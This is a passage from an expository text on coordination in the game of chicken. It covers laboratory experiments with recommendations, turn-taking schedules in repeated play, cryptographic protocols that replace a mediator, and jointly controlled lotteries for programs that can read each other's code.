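A fair coin gives both players the same chances, but after the toss one of them must accept the smaller payoff. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, varied how much smaller that payoff was. They used Battle of the Sexes, a relative of chicken in which both players get nothing unless exactly one gives way. A computer told one player at random to give way and the other to insist.

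People told to give way obeyed 84% of the time when the two payoffs were 10 and 7, but only 41% of the time when they were 13 and 1. People told to insist did so about nine times in ten in every version. Anbarcı and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unfair outcomes, which leads some people to prefer both players getting nothing over getting 1 themselves while the other gets 13.

Their own figures are also consistent with a simpler motive for refusing to give way, which is to earn more money. In the 13-and-1 game, 8% of the people told to insist gave way instead. Someone who refused to give way therefore earned 13 about one time in twelve, for an average of about 1.1, slightly more than the 0.9 average for obeying. Other rounds of the experiment, in which one player chose whether the pair should receive recommendations at all, separate the two motives better. In those rounds,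 when the payoffs were 10 and 1, people told to insist did so 98% of the time, so refusing to give way earned 0.2 on average and obeying earned almost 1. Half of those told to give way still refused. Unless they badly misjudged their opponents, they were giving up money to avoid the unequal split.

Unequal odds of getting the favourable recommendation seem to bother people less than unequal payoffs. Anbarcı and colleagues report that Kurz, Orland and Posadzy (2017) varied each player's odds and found little effect on how often people followed the recommendations.

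### Signals without instructions

In all these experiments, the recommendation named a move. Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016), in *Coordination via correlation*, tested what happens when it does not. Their participants in Hong Kong played 60 rounds of Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 9 and 3. In some groups the computer announced one of the two moves at random to both players, and in others it announced one of two symbols, "@" or "#". Among people with changing partners, announcements that named a move led to successful coordination in 91% of rounds. The symbols managed 58%, hardly better than the 55% that people achieved with no announcement. Some groups did learn to use the symbols, but they did not all give them the same meaning. (People with a fixed partner often ignored the announcements and took turns.)

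The 91% is also far above the result for Duffy and Feltovich's coin in chicken, where exactly one player dared in only 56.5% of rounds, even though the winner and loser received the same payoffs of 9 and 3. The experiments differ in length and other ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that the payoff for mutual yielding was 7 in chicken and 0 in Battle of the Sexes. *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium* (Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier comparison by Bone, Drouvelis and Ray that found the same pattern. A coin may therefore work better in Game B, where mutual yielding wastes most of the prize, than in Game A.

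Friedman and colleagues removed the signal, leaving players with only the record of past play to guide them. Pairs played chicken for 50 periods with payoffs of 600, 500, 200 and 100. When people saw little more than what each move would have earned them so far, exactly one player dared in 85% of the later periods, and play came close to the equilibria in which one player exploits the other. When they could also see the payoff table and their partner's moves and earnings, both yielded 58% of the time, but crashes rose from 7% to 17%. Neither group reached a fair arrangement that avoided crashes.

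People are better at inventing a signal when they know how the players will respond to it. Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024), in *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, asked participants to design recommendation schemes for robots that obey whenever obeying is in their interest. In two versions of chicken, 93% and 96% of participants found, within five attempts, a scheme that the robots would follow, but only 18% and 30% found the best fair one. Participants' first attempts tended to recommend mutual yielding too often, a flaw shared with the "very good" scheme, and many then overcorrected.

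### What reading code would change

Two programs with the same text are in a better position than these students, because each can be certain that the other will read the coin the same way and follow it. That certainty exceeds the 75% confidence that an agent told to "yield" needs in Game B.

The "very good" scheme would have failed even if players had been certain that their opponents would obey, because a player with that certainty has the most to gain by daring. The scheme also needs a fallback move. Tennenholtz's three-line program has one, and two players who both submitted it in Duffy and Feltovich's game would get 7 each, more than any of the four schemes offered.

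## Taking turns in a repeated game

Agents that play each other repeatedly can share the winning role without a random signal. Player 1 dares and player 2 yields in odd-numbered rounds, and they swap roles in even-numbered rounds. The round number replaces the shared coin, and each agent can count rounds for itself.

Game theorists usually assume that players care less about later rounds. A payoff one round ahead counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. δ can also be the probability that the game continues after each round, so δ = 0.9 fits a game that lasts ten rounds on average. Payoffs in this section are averages per round, weighted by δ, unless labeled as totals.

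### Why nobody gains by daring out of turn

Suppose each agent follows the schedule whatever has happened so far. If one agent departs from it, only that round's payoffs change, because the other agent's later moves stay the same. The moves scheduled for each round form a strict Nash equilibrium of chicken, so the agent that departs gets a lower payoff in that round. For example, an agent that dares when it is due to yield gets 0 instead of 1. Since every departure lowers the agent's payoff, no series of departures can leave it better off.

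This proof doesn't use the discount factor δ, so rotation is stable even between agents that care only about the current round. The proof also holds after any history, including a long run of crashes. Strict rotation is therefore subgame perfect for any δ, meaning that it remains an equilibrium from every point the game could reach.

The argument applies to every schedule that fixes in advance which agent dares in each round, even one in which player 1 always dares. Like the reasons for obeying a traffic light, it does not depend on fairness, so agents need some other reason to choose the fair schedule.

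Rotation, unlike many cooperative arrangements, also survives when both agents know which round is the last. In a prisoner's dilemma of known length, neither agent has a selfish reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither can be rewarded there for cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round. In chicken, yielding is still the best reply to an agent that dares in the last round, so this reasoning does not rule out rotation.

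Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012) made this point about a related game in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* and tested it on students at the California Institute of Technology. Two players each asked for a high or a low payoff, such as 30 or 10 points, and got nothing if they asked for the same one. In three of the five two-player sessions, everyone knew the game would end after 20 rounds. Pairs in those sessions still asked for different payoffs in 92% of the rounds after they first did so. Across all five sessions, 81% of pairings alternated perfectly from the first round in which they asked for different payoffs to the end.

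A known final round harms turn-taking more when yielding lowers a player's own payoff whatever the other player does. Sibly and Tisdell (2023), in *Cooperation and turn taking in finitely-repeated prisoners' dilemmas*, used a prisoner's dilemma in which a pair earned the most by taking turns. Half of the pairs took turns, and 37.5% of all pairs kept doing so through the final round, although the player who yielded in that round could have earned more by refusing.

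### Both yielding in Game A needs a threat

Both yielding pays 4 a round in Game A, compared with 3 for taking turns, but the agents need a threat to hold it together. Suppose that both yield until one of them dares alone, and that the offender must then yield in every later round while the other dares. An agent that keeps to the arrangement gets 4 in every round. An agent that breaks it gets 5 once and 1 from then on. Keeping to it is at least as good when

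4/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/4. In general the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − S). The threat is credible because every round of the punishment is an equilibrium of chicken, so neither agent gains by abandoning it.

A milder threat works almost as well. If the agents respond to an offence by taking turns from then on, with the offender yielding first, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/3.

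When the agents know which round is last, they cannot both yield in it, since either would gain by daring. They can still both yield for most of the game. Without discounting, for example, they can both yield until two rounds remain, and then each can dare alone once. An agent that dares alone earlier gains 1 in that round, but it then has to yield in both of the last two rounds and earns 2 in total from them instead of 6.

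### The advantage of going first

Rotation slightly favours the agent that dares first, since its good turns always come one round earlier. Its average payoff is (T + δS)/(1 + δ) and the other agent's is (S + δT)/(1 + δ), so the gap between them is

(T − S)(1 − δ)/(1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9, the agents average 3.11 and 2.89 in both games, a gap of 0.21. If δ is the probability that the game continues, the gap arises because the first agent is one good turn ahead when the game ends after an odd number of rounds, while the two are level when it ends after an even number. The first agent's lead in total points is never more than 4. A fresh coin toss in every round gives the agents equal expected payoffs, but luck can separate their totals much further. After ten tosses, the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of about 12.6 points.

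The agents can toss a coin just once, to decide who dares first. Each then has an expected payoff of 3, and the whole series needs only one public random number, though the agent who dares first still starts ahead.

Another remedy is to change the order of the turns. The Thue–Morse order starts with player 1 and then repeatedly adds a copy of everything so far with the players swapped. This gives 1 2, then 1 2 2 1, then 1 2 2 1 2 1 1 2, and so on. The player who went second in one pair of turns often goes first in the next, and the same correction applies to pairs of pairs. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2010) gave formulas for the gap under several orders in *Symmetric players in repeated games*, an early draft of the same work. With δ = 0.9 and the payoffs of Games A and B, the results are:

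| Order in which the players dare | Gap per round |
|---|---|
| 1 2, repeated | 0.21 |
| 1 2 2 1, repeated | 0.022 |
| Thue–Morse | 0.0012 |

Kuzmics and colleagues proved that for any given length, the Thue–Morse order is fairer than every repeating pattern of that length once the players are patient enough. They also showed that very patient players arrive at this order if they always give the next good turn to whoever is behind.

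They doubted that people would use the Thue–Morse order, because no machine with a fixed number of internal states can produce it, while plain alternation needs hardly any memory. In one session, the screen showed each player the running difference in earnings, to encourage them to favour whoever was behind. Even so, 74% of pairings alternated perfectly from their first success. A program can produce the Thue–Morse order in one line. It numbers the rounds from 0, writes each round's number in binary, and lets player 1 dare if the number of ones is even. An opponent that reads the code can check that line as easily as a rule that alternates between odd and even rounds.

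### Finding out who goes first

All these schedules need a player 1. Agents without labels have to create a difference between themselves by playing. Luce and Raiffa guessed in 1957 that players would manage this "after some preliminary jockeying", a remark that Lau and Mui (2005) quote in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*. They turned the guess into a precise strategy, called "turn taking with independent randomizations":

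1. In the first round, each agent dares with probability q, independently of the other.
2. If both make the same move, they try again with the same odds.
3. Once exactly one of them has dared, they take turns. Each agent plays the move that the other played in the round before.
4. If either agent breaks the pattern, they return to independent draws. (The 2005 version punished a breach with the one-round mixed equilibrium instead.)

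A game might begin like this, with the payoffs of Game B:

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dares | dares | 0, 0 |
| 2 | yields | yields | 2, 2 |
| 3 | yields | dares | 1, 5 |
| 4 | dares | yields | 5, 1 |
| 5 | yields | dares | 1, 5 |

The agents must choose q so that neither prefers one move to the other while they are still drawing. Let V₁ be the total discounted payoff of an agent that is about to take the first good turn, V₂ that of an agent about to yield first, and V₀ that of an agent still drawing. Then V₁ = (T + δS)/(1 − δ²), V₂ = (S + δT)/(1 − δ²), and the equilibrium condition is

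V₀ = q(P + δV₀) + (1 − q)V₁ = qV₂ + (1 − q)(R + δV₀).

The middle expression is the value of daring. With probability q the other agent dares too, and they crash and try again. Otherwise the agent gets the first good turn. The expression on the right is the value of yielding, worked out in the same way.

In *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, Lau and Mui (2011) extended the strategy to chicken. They proved that if T + S > 2R, then for every δ exactly one q meets the condition. This result covers Game B but not Game A.

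For Game B with δ = 0.9, the totals are V₁ = 31.05, V₂ = 28.95 and V₀ = 28.16, and q is 0.507. Exactly one agent dares in about half of the rounds in which they draw, so on average they settle the order in the second round. Each averages 2.82, close to the 3 they would average if they knew the order from the start. In a single round of Game B, agents without labels dare three quarters of the time and average 1.25. They dare less when they expect to take turns because the loser's turn comes next, so winning the first turn is worth only 2.1 points in total.

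The expectation of taking turns affects how the agents play before the turns begin. Suppose instead that the first agent to dare alone could go on daring for ever. The same kind of calculation gives q = 0.976. The agents would crash in 95% of the rounds in which they were drawing, they would need 21 rounds on average to settle who dares, and each would average 1.00, no more than an agent gets by always giving way. Kuzmics and colleagues proved for their own game that an unequal split after the search always causes a loss of this kind, and that greater patience does not eliminate it. Lau and Mui found a smaller version of the effect in Battle of the Sexes, where turns of one round each give higher payoffs than longer turns because agents compete harder for a long first turn.

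Lau and Mui show that agents in chicken can settle the order of turns sooner when the good turn becomes better and the bad turn worse. If crashes are bad enough, agents start by daring less than half the time, and a bigger difference between the turns moves them closer to the even odds that settle the order fastest. The effect is small, and in Lau and Mui's example the wait stays close to two rounds throughout.

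Programs can follow the copying rule in step 3 without a shared clock, which is a practical advantage. If two programs followed a strict schedule but their round counters differed by one, they would alternate forever between crashing and both yielding, and would average about 2 in Game A and 1 in Game B. Programs that use Lau and Mui's strategy would detect the identical moves and draw again.

### How people start taking turns

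Cason, Lau and Mui (2012), in *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, studied how people start taking turns. They ran 12 sessions with 192 students at the University of Hong Kong. Each student played up to seven matches, each with a new partner, and after every round the roll of a ten-sided die ended the match with probability 1/10.

In the game, two fishermen each choose a good spot or a bad spot, and they split the catch if they choose the same one. In each session, half of the students played a low-conflict version and half played a high-conflict version. Taking turns gave an average of 70 in both versions.

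| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Alone at the good spot | 98 | 120 |
| Alone at the bad spot | 42 | 20 |
| Both at the good spot | 49 each | 60 each |
| Both at the bad spot | 21 each | 10 each |
| Gain from refusing the bad turn | 7 | 40 |
| Discount factor that rotation requires | above 1/7 | above 2/3 |
| Pairs that took turns | 40% | 19% |

This is a harder test than chicken, because the good spot is the better choice whatever the other player does. A player who takes the bad turn gives up 7 or 40 points immediately, and only the prospect of later good turns can make up for it. The continuation probability of 0.9 was high enough for taking turns to be an equilibrium in both versions.

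The last row of the table counts only matches that lasted more than four rounds. In those matches, the share of pairs that took turns rose from 18% in the first match to 52% in the last two under low conflict, and from 4% to 24% under high conflict. Whether a pair took turns depended mostly on the players' prior experience. When neither player had taken turns in an earlier match, 20% of pairs did so under low conflict and 7% under high conflict, compared with every pair when both players had. Pairs rarely stopped taking turns once they had started, doing so in only 9 of all 664 matches.

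Rotations most often began when one player chose the bad spot in the first round and the other chose it in the second. Cason and colleagues call the player who starts the pattern a teacher. In 42 cases, they could identify a teacher and only one player had experience of taking turns. The experienced player was the teacher in 29 of them. Some teachers were persistent, including one who alternated for 11 rounds while the partner kept going to the good spot. That partner began to take turns only after the teacher had apparently given up.

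Teaching a partner to take turns would carry a different risk in chicken. When the partner dares, the teacher loses nothing by yielding, since the alternative is a crash. The teacher risks a crash in the next round, when it dares in its turn and the partner may dare again.

The students' success also depended on taking turns being the best arrangement in their game. Friedman and colleagues' pairs reached no fair rotation in a version of chicken where, as in Game A, mutual yielding was worth more than taking turns.

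### Daring until the other gives in

The proof that rotation is stable assumes that the other agent returns to the schedule after a crash. An agent might instead dare in every round, hoping that its opponent will learn to yield. Until the opponent does, the agent's payoff is unchanged in the rounds when it was due to dare, but it gets 0 instead of 1 in the others, so it loses about half a point per round on average. The opponent gets 0 instead of 5 in those other rounds, and against an agent that is certain to dare, it can get at most 1, by yielding.

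If the opponent does give in, the persistent agent gets 5 instead of 1 in every second round. Suppose that this happens after n crashes, counted from the first round in which the persistent agent was due to yield. The attempt pays if the discounted gain of 4 in each later bad turn exceeds the loss of 1 in each crash, which means

4δ²ⁿ > 1 − δ²ⁿ, or δ²ⁿ > 1/5.

In general, the threshold is (S − P)/(T − P). With δ = 0.9, an agent gains by daring if the opponent gives in after seven crashes or fewer. It also gains on average by daring out of turn once and returning to rotation if that fails, provided it has more than about a 6% chance of making the opponent yield permanently.

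Against strict rotation that chance is zero, because the schedule ignores crashes. Agents that adapt are easier to exploit. In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone (2001) paired fixed strategies with Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much each move earns. Their version of chicken had payoffs of 3.5, 3, 1.5 and 1. A strategy called Bully, which always dares in this game, averaged about 3.37 over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds, because the learners had come to yield except when trying random moves. A strategy called Godfather yielded if the learner had yielded in the previous round and dared otherwise. It averaged 2.95 against a learner that remembered its own last move, which was less than Bully earned. Littman and Stone remarked that two smart players would each try to appear unyielding, creating a "meta-game of chicken" in which each delays learning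 for as long as possible.

Fully rational agents can also give in to persistent daring if they doubt whom they face. In *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests*, Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005) studied games in which one player's firmest move gives that player the best possible payoff and holds the other to the minmax payoff. Chicken is such a game. They assumed a small probability that player 1 is a type that always plays this move, and a much smaller probability of other unusual types. They proved that in every Nash equilibrium, an ordinary player 1 gets close to the best payoff, T, when both players are patient enough.

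Each crash makes player 2 more likely to believe that player 1 will never yield. Player 2 can rationally hold out for only a limited number of rounds, and that limit does not grow with patience, so in a long game the crashes make up a negligible share of player 1's payoff. An ordinary player 1 would therefore imitate the stubborn type instead of taking turns. This result holds only if the doubt is about player 1 alone. If either player might be the stubborn type, Cripps and colleagues expect a war of attrition, in which both hold out until one gives in.

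This doubt need not arise between programs that can read each other. If player 2's program can see that player 1's code contains only the rotation schedule, player 1 cannot build a reputation for stubbornness. If player 1 can see that player 2's code contains the same schedule, with no rule for learning from crashes, it knows that it will never gain by daring out of turn. But a player who finds a learning rule in the opponent's code can work out how many crashes it takes to make that program yield, and submit a program that dares for exactly that long.

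A program can punish an opponent that dares out of turn by using daring as its fallback move in every later round. The offender then gets at most 1 in each of those rounds, instead of the roughly 3 it would have got from rotation. But this also makes mistakes permanent. If two programs that both follow the rotation have different round numbers and crash, each records an offence by the other, and they crash in every later round.

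## Encrypted messages in place of a mediator

Aumann's three-event device gives each player an average of 10/3 in Game A, a third of a point more than a public coin does. But someone has to draw the event and tell each player only its own move. In 2000, Dodis and colleagues showed that two players can do this for themselves by exchanging encrypted messages, as long as neither has the computing power to break the encryption.

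### Why two players cannot do it by plain talk

Bárány (1992), in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune*, proved that players can replace the mediator with plain conversation if at least four people take part. The game can still have only two players, with the other participants helping to hide information from them. Laclau, Vida and Azacis (2024), in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information*, strengthened the result so that the players' plans make sense at every stage of the conversation, including stages they do not expect to reach.

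As Vida and Forges (2011) explain in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, two players alone cannot imitate a mediator's private recommendations, because both know every message that passes between them. Each can toss coins in private, but after the conversation their secrets are related only through messages that both have seen. They are then in the same position as after a public signal, so an equal split in Game A gives them at most 3 each. Encryption makes no difference to players with unlimited computing power, because each could calculate the other's secret key and read everything.

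Players can get round this limit without encryption. *Correlation Without Mediation* (Ben-Porath, 1998) gives a procedure for players who can pass each other urns as well as talk. *Correlation through Language Games* (Blume, 2025) uses messages that players sometimes fail to understand. In one example, a physician and a lawyer play chicken with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0. Each sends a random message in the jargon of their own profession, and the two messages together act as a coin toss. Each understands the other's message with probability 2/3. A player who doesn't understand it cannot tell who won the toss, and yields. The three outcomes without a crash are then equally likely, and each player averages 11/3, compared with 3.5 from an ordinary coin.

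In Game A, a player who missed the result of the toss would gain by daring. But Blume shows that other conversations of this kind can produce every correlated equilibrium of chicken. These conversations work only if players are unsure what their opponents understood, and a program might find this out by reading its opponent's code.

### Drawing a pair from an encrypted list

Dodis and colleagues replace the mediator with a procedure in which the players themselves draw a pair of moves at random from a list. For Aumann's device, the list is (dare, yield), (yield, yield) and (yield, dare). One player, the Preparer, must learn only the first move in the drawn pair, and the other, the Chooser, must learn only the second.

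For this they need a form of encryption in which anyone can turn an encrypted message into a fresh encryption of the same message without being able to read it. ElGamal encryption has this property. The Preparer picks a secret number x and publishes h = gˣ, where g is a fixed element of a suitable mathematical group. To encrypt a message m, a player picks a random number r and computes

(gʳ, m · hʳ).

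The Preparer can recover m by raising the first part to the power x, which gives hʳ, and dividing the second part by the result. Anyone can re-encrypt the message by picking a random t and multiplying the two parts by gᵗ and hᵗ, which gives (gʳ⁺ᵗ, m · hʳ⁺ᵗ). This is still an encryption of m, and because t is random, not even the Preparer can tell which earlier encryption of m it came from.

The draw then takes four steps:

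1. Permute and encrypt. The Preparer shuffles the three pairs, encrypts each of the six moves separately with its own random number, and sends the encrypted list.
2. Choose and blind. The Chooser picks a position in the list at random, re-encrypts the first move in that position and sends it back.
3. Decrypt. The Preparer decrypts this move, which is its recommendation. It then reveals the second move of every pair, in the shuffled order, along with the random numbers it used to encrypt them.
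4. Verify. The Chooser looks up the second move in its chosen position and encrypts it again with the revealed random number. If the result matches what the Preparer sent in step 1, that move is the Chooser's recommendation.

Suppose the shuffle puts the pairs in this order:

| Position | Preparer's move | Chooser's move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yield | yield |
| 2 | yield | dare |
| 3 | dare | yield |

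If the Chooser picks position 2, the Preparer decrypts "yield". It can work out that the Chooser picked position 1 or 2, but not which, so it thinks the Chooser is equally likely to yield or dare. The Chooser finds "dare" in position 2 and knows the Preparer's move must be "yield", since no pair has both players daring. If the Chooser had picked position 1 or 3, it would have found "yield" and would not have known whether the Preparer's move was "yield" or "dare". Each player learns exactly what Aumann's mediator would have told it.

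Without random numbers in the encryption, the two encrypted copies of "yield" in the Preparer's column would look the same, and the Chooser could pick out "dare" as the odd one. If the Chooser returned the first move without re-encrypting it, the Preparer would recognise its position and know the Chooser's recommendation too.

The odds are right as long as either player randomises properly. A Chooser that always picks position 1 still gets a random pair if the Preparer has shuffled the list, and a random choice of position makes up for a bad shuffle. Players can change the odds by repeating pairs. A list of 20 with seven copies of (dare, yield), seven of (yield, dare) and six of (yield, yield) gives the 35%, 35% and 30% odds at which a player does worse on average by disobeying.

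### How each side could cheat

These steps are safe between players who follow the instructions. A player who is willing to send false messages could do better than 10/3:

| Way to cheat | Cheater's average in Game A | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| The Preparer replaces (yield, yield) with a second (dare, yield) | 11/3 | Proof after step 1 |
| The Chooser sends a new encryption of "yield" in step 2 and dares | 5 | Proof after step 2 |
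| On decrypting "yield", the Preparer pretends that the Chooser's "dare" was in the position it knows the Chooser did not pick, and dares | 5 | Check in step 4 |

The altered list in the first row would look normal when the Preparer revealed the Chooser's moves, because those moves would still be one "dare" and two "yields". After step 1, the Preparer therefore has to give a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted list is a shuffled copy of the agreed one. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without disclosing anything else, such as the order of the pairs. After step 2, the Chooser proves that the message it sent back is a re-encryption of one of the first moves in the list. Dodis and colleagues found that a slightly weaker kind of proof is enough here.

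Step 4 needs no such proof. A given move and random number produce only one encrypted message, so if the Preparer lies about the move in the Chooser's position, the result will not match.

The exchange takes five messages. Most of the computation is in the proofs, which need about 1.5nk re-encryptions for a list of n pairs, where k sets the level of security. With three pairs and k = 100, that is about 450 re-encryptions.

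### The player who stops early

The Preparer learns its recommendation before the Chooser does. If it decrypts "yield", it might break off the exchange, leaving the Chooser without a recommendation. Cryptography alone cannot prevent this. But as Dodis and Rabin point out in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, the players still have to play the game after the messages stop, so the Chooser can respond with its move.

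In Dodis and colleagues' protocol, a player punishes the other for cheating by holding it to its minmax payoff, which in chicken means daring. Stopping early counts as cheating. In Game A, a Preparer that has decrypted "yield" expects 2.5 if it carries on, but at most 1 if it stops. The Chooser has even less reason to stop, because it learns nothing about its own recommendation until the last message arrives.

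This works in every two-player game because no recommendation in a correlated equilibrium is worth less than the minmax payoff. A player who expected less would do better to disobey. Dodis and colleagues used this fact to prove that, if secure two-party protocols exist, players can achieve the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium of a two-player game by talking before they play. Their strategies form a computational Nash equilibrium, which means that no player with realistic computing power can gain more than a negligible amount by changing its own strategy. The definition allows negligible gains because a player always has a tiny chance of guessing the secret key.

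### When the punishment is an empty threat

In some games, punishing a cheat also hurts the punisher. Nash equilibrium still allows players to threaten such punishment, because it requires each player's strategy to be optimal only when the other player follows theirs, and in that case nobody has to punish anyone. But a cheat who thinks the other player won't carry out the threat has no reason to fear it. Dodis and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and announced a version of their theorem with credible threats for "interesting" equilibria.

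Game theorists usually rule out empty threats by requiring an equilibrium to be subgame perfect, meaning that the players' strategies remain an equilibrium from every point in the game. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, argued that this is too strict for encrypted messages. For any particular encrypted message, some program has the answer built in and can "decrypt" it at once, so no single program plays best after every message. They proposed the weaker condition that no player can gain by defying the other's threat, assuming that the other then reacts rationally.

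To meet this condition, Gradwohl and colleagues have the other player respond to an early stop by playing the Nash equilibrium that is worst for the player who stopped. The punisher has no reason to back out, since its move is a best reply in that equilibrium. Their proof covers mixtures of Nash equilibria for which no other such mixture is better for both players. In Game A this includes the fair coin, which gives each player 3, but not Aumann's device.

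Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen (2013), in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, showed that players can reach a correlated equilibrium without empty threats exactly when every recommendation gives its recipient an expected payoff at least as high as that player's worst Nash equilibrium. For every number of moves above three, they constructed games with attractive correlated equilibria that fail this test. In these games, one player expects less after a bad recommendation than it would get in the only Nash equilibrium. That player can respond by sending the other everything it has seen during the exchange. Once it has no secrets left, the only credible way to continue is to play the Nash equilibrium. Changing which player learns its recommendation first does not help, because a player can still reveal what it has seen after both have their recommendations.

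Chicken passes this test whatever the payoffs. A player's worst Nash equilibrium is the one in which it yields while the other player dares, which gives it S. A recommendation to yield is worth some average of R and S, which is never less than S. A player will obey a recommendation to dare only if daring is worth at least as much as yielding, so that recommendation is also worth at least S. In Game A, the recommendations are worth 2.5 and 5, compared with 1 in the worst equilibrium.

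In chicken, punishing a cheat is also profitable. If the Preparer stops early and then yields, the Chooser gets 5 by daring, more than the 10/3 it expected from the draw. The threat is credible as long as the Chooser expects the cheat to yield. But a Preparer that stops early and then dares would get 5 if the Chooser yielded. Gradwohl and colleagues considered the objection that a player who has already broken the rules may not play the prescribed equilibrium. They replied that once both players know which equilibrium comes next, neither has a reason to leave it. That is true, but chicken has another equilibrium that the cheat would prefer, and their reply leaves open why both players would expect the one that punishes it.

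Readable code can settle this if the Chooser's program specifies daring as its fallback move. The players must also agree about who stopped. If the connection fails and each program treats the other as the one that stopped, both players dare and crash.

### How much has to stay secret

Hubáček and colleagues also showed that the best fair payoff in chicken can require a demanding kind of cryptography. In their version, with payoffs of 21, 15, 6 and 0, the best fair device is again Aumann's and pays each player 14. They proved that any conversation that achieves this payoff in a computational Nash equilibrium would also give the players a method of oblivious transfer. In one form of oblivious transfer, a sender transmits a bit that arrives only half the time, and never learns whether it arrived. One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, are a weaker assumption, and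 they are enough for players who only want to mix Nash equilibria, as with a fair coin.

The proof depends on the player who is told to yield. In that version, as in Game A, this player is exactly indifferent between obeying and daring, so it can profit from any clue about the other's recommendation. If it could always tell when both had been told to yield, it would dare in those cases and raise its average in Game A from 10/3 to 11/3, while the other player's average would fall to 7/3.

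The list of 20 pairs leaves some margin for leaks. Before any leak, a player told to yield believes the odds are 7 to 6 that the other will dare. A leaked clue makes daring profitable only if it is more than 7/6 times as likely to appear when both are told to yield as when the other is told to dare.

### Players that can read each other's memory

Agents that can inspect each other's internal state as well as their code may be able to read all of each other's secrets. A Preparer that can see which position the Chooser picked gets the 11/3 described above. If the Chooser can read the Preparer's secret key before step 2, it can decrypt the whole list and pick (yield, dare) every time, which gives it 5 and leaves the Preparer with 1. The proof after step 2 does not prevent this, because the Chooser did pick an entry from the list.

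If both agents can see both recommendations, the draw becomes a public signal, which gives them at most 3 each in a fair arrangement. Agents that can bind themselves get 4 each from Tennenholtz's three-line program, which requires no secrets. The encrypted draw is more useful to agents that can show each other how they run the protocol but cannot prove what they will do afterwards, perhaps because an owner can overrule the program's final move.

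Such agents need readable code with unreadable keys and memory. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes full from partial transparency. Under full transparency, each program receives the other's exact program. Under partial transparency, it receives only a belief, a probability distribution over the programs the other player might have submitted. If programs that differ only in their keys count as different programs, the encrypted draw needs a belief that identifies all of the opponent's code but treats every key as equally likely.

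A program can keep its key secret by generating it from private random numbers after its opponent has read the code. If the program has no private randomness, the opponent can run the same code and get the same key. The opponent must also be unable to read the program's memory while the protocol runs.

Secure hardware offers a practical version. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that hides its memory from the rest of the computer. It can prove to outsiders which code it is running through a process called remote attestation. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of such hardware, describes a system called Omega in which agents include an attested identity in their messages, so that others can check their software before working with them. *Conditional Recall* (2025) discusses agents that use such hardware to forget information credibly. A Preparer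 could use the same technique to show that it had erased its key.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a limit of attestation. Attestation identifies the code that is running, but another agent can judge that code only if it knows what the code is. Agents that use a published protocol can meet this condition easily, while agents with proprietary code cannot. A zero-knowledge proof that hidden code is safe does not solve the problem by itself, because the agent might be running different code. The proof has to refer to the same code that the hardware attests.

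Players who trust such hardware could also use it as the mediator. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) puts several agents inside a single secure environment that processes their private data and keeps it secret. A program in that environment could draw one of Aumann's three events and give each player only its own move, so the players would not need the encrypted list or the proofs. They would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, whereas the protocol of Dodis and colleagues requires them to trust only the encryption.

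In Game B, players do not need private recommendations because a plain coin already gives them the best fair payoff. Dodis and colleagues treat coin tossing as a special case of their draw in which both players learn the same thing, so the result does not have to stay secret from either player.

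## A contract with two sealed numbers

Two players who only want a fair coin can each supply a number and let the two numbers together decide who wins, without an outside beacon or an encrypted list. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, illustrate this with two people who both want something they cannot split, such as custody of a child. If one insists and the other yields, they get 3 and 2 respectively. Otherwise both get nothing. Each person submits a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2, together with a contract. If the numbers match, the contract has the first person insist and the second yield. If they differ, the roles are reversed.

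In chicken, the winner dares instead of insisting. The payoffs are the same in Games A and B:

| | Player 2 submits 1 | Player 2 submits 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 submits 1 | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Player 1 submits 2 | 1, 5 | 5, 1 |

A player who chooses the number by tossing a fair coin has an even chance of a match, and so averages 3, whatever number the opponent submits.

A player who doesn't randomise takes a risk. If player 2 submits 1 in 70% of games and player 1 notices, player 1 can submit 1 every time and average 3.8, which leaves player 2 with 2.2.

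Game theorists call this kind of draw a jointly controlled lottery. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) defines it as a public randomization device that the players generate themselves. Each player has to trust only their own coin, while users of a beacon have to trust its operators.

Engineers use the same idea to protect random number generators from attack. *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins* (Solan, Solan and Solan, 2018) describes a system that takes one bit from each of several generators and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If one generator is fair, an attacker who controls all the others cannot change the odds.

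This rule fails if the coins are biased. Suppose both players' coins land heads 60% of the time and player 1 wins on a match. Player 1 can then win 60% of the time by always reporting heads. Solan and colleagues solve this by scoring many pairs of tosses. For these coins, a pair of heads scores −0.16, one head and one tail score 0.24, and a pair of tails scores −0.36. The average score is zero if either player tosses honestly, whatever the other reports. The players add up the scores until the sum of the squared scores reaches a preset limit, and player 1 wins if the total score is positive. By raising the limit, they can bring the odds as close to even as they like.

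### A device for any odds

Kalai and colleagues extend the envelopes to draws with any odds. Each player submits a device with three parts:

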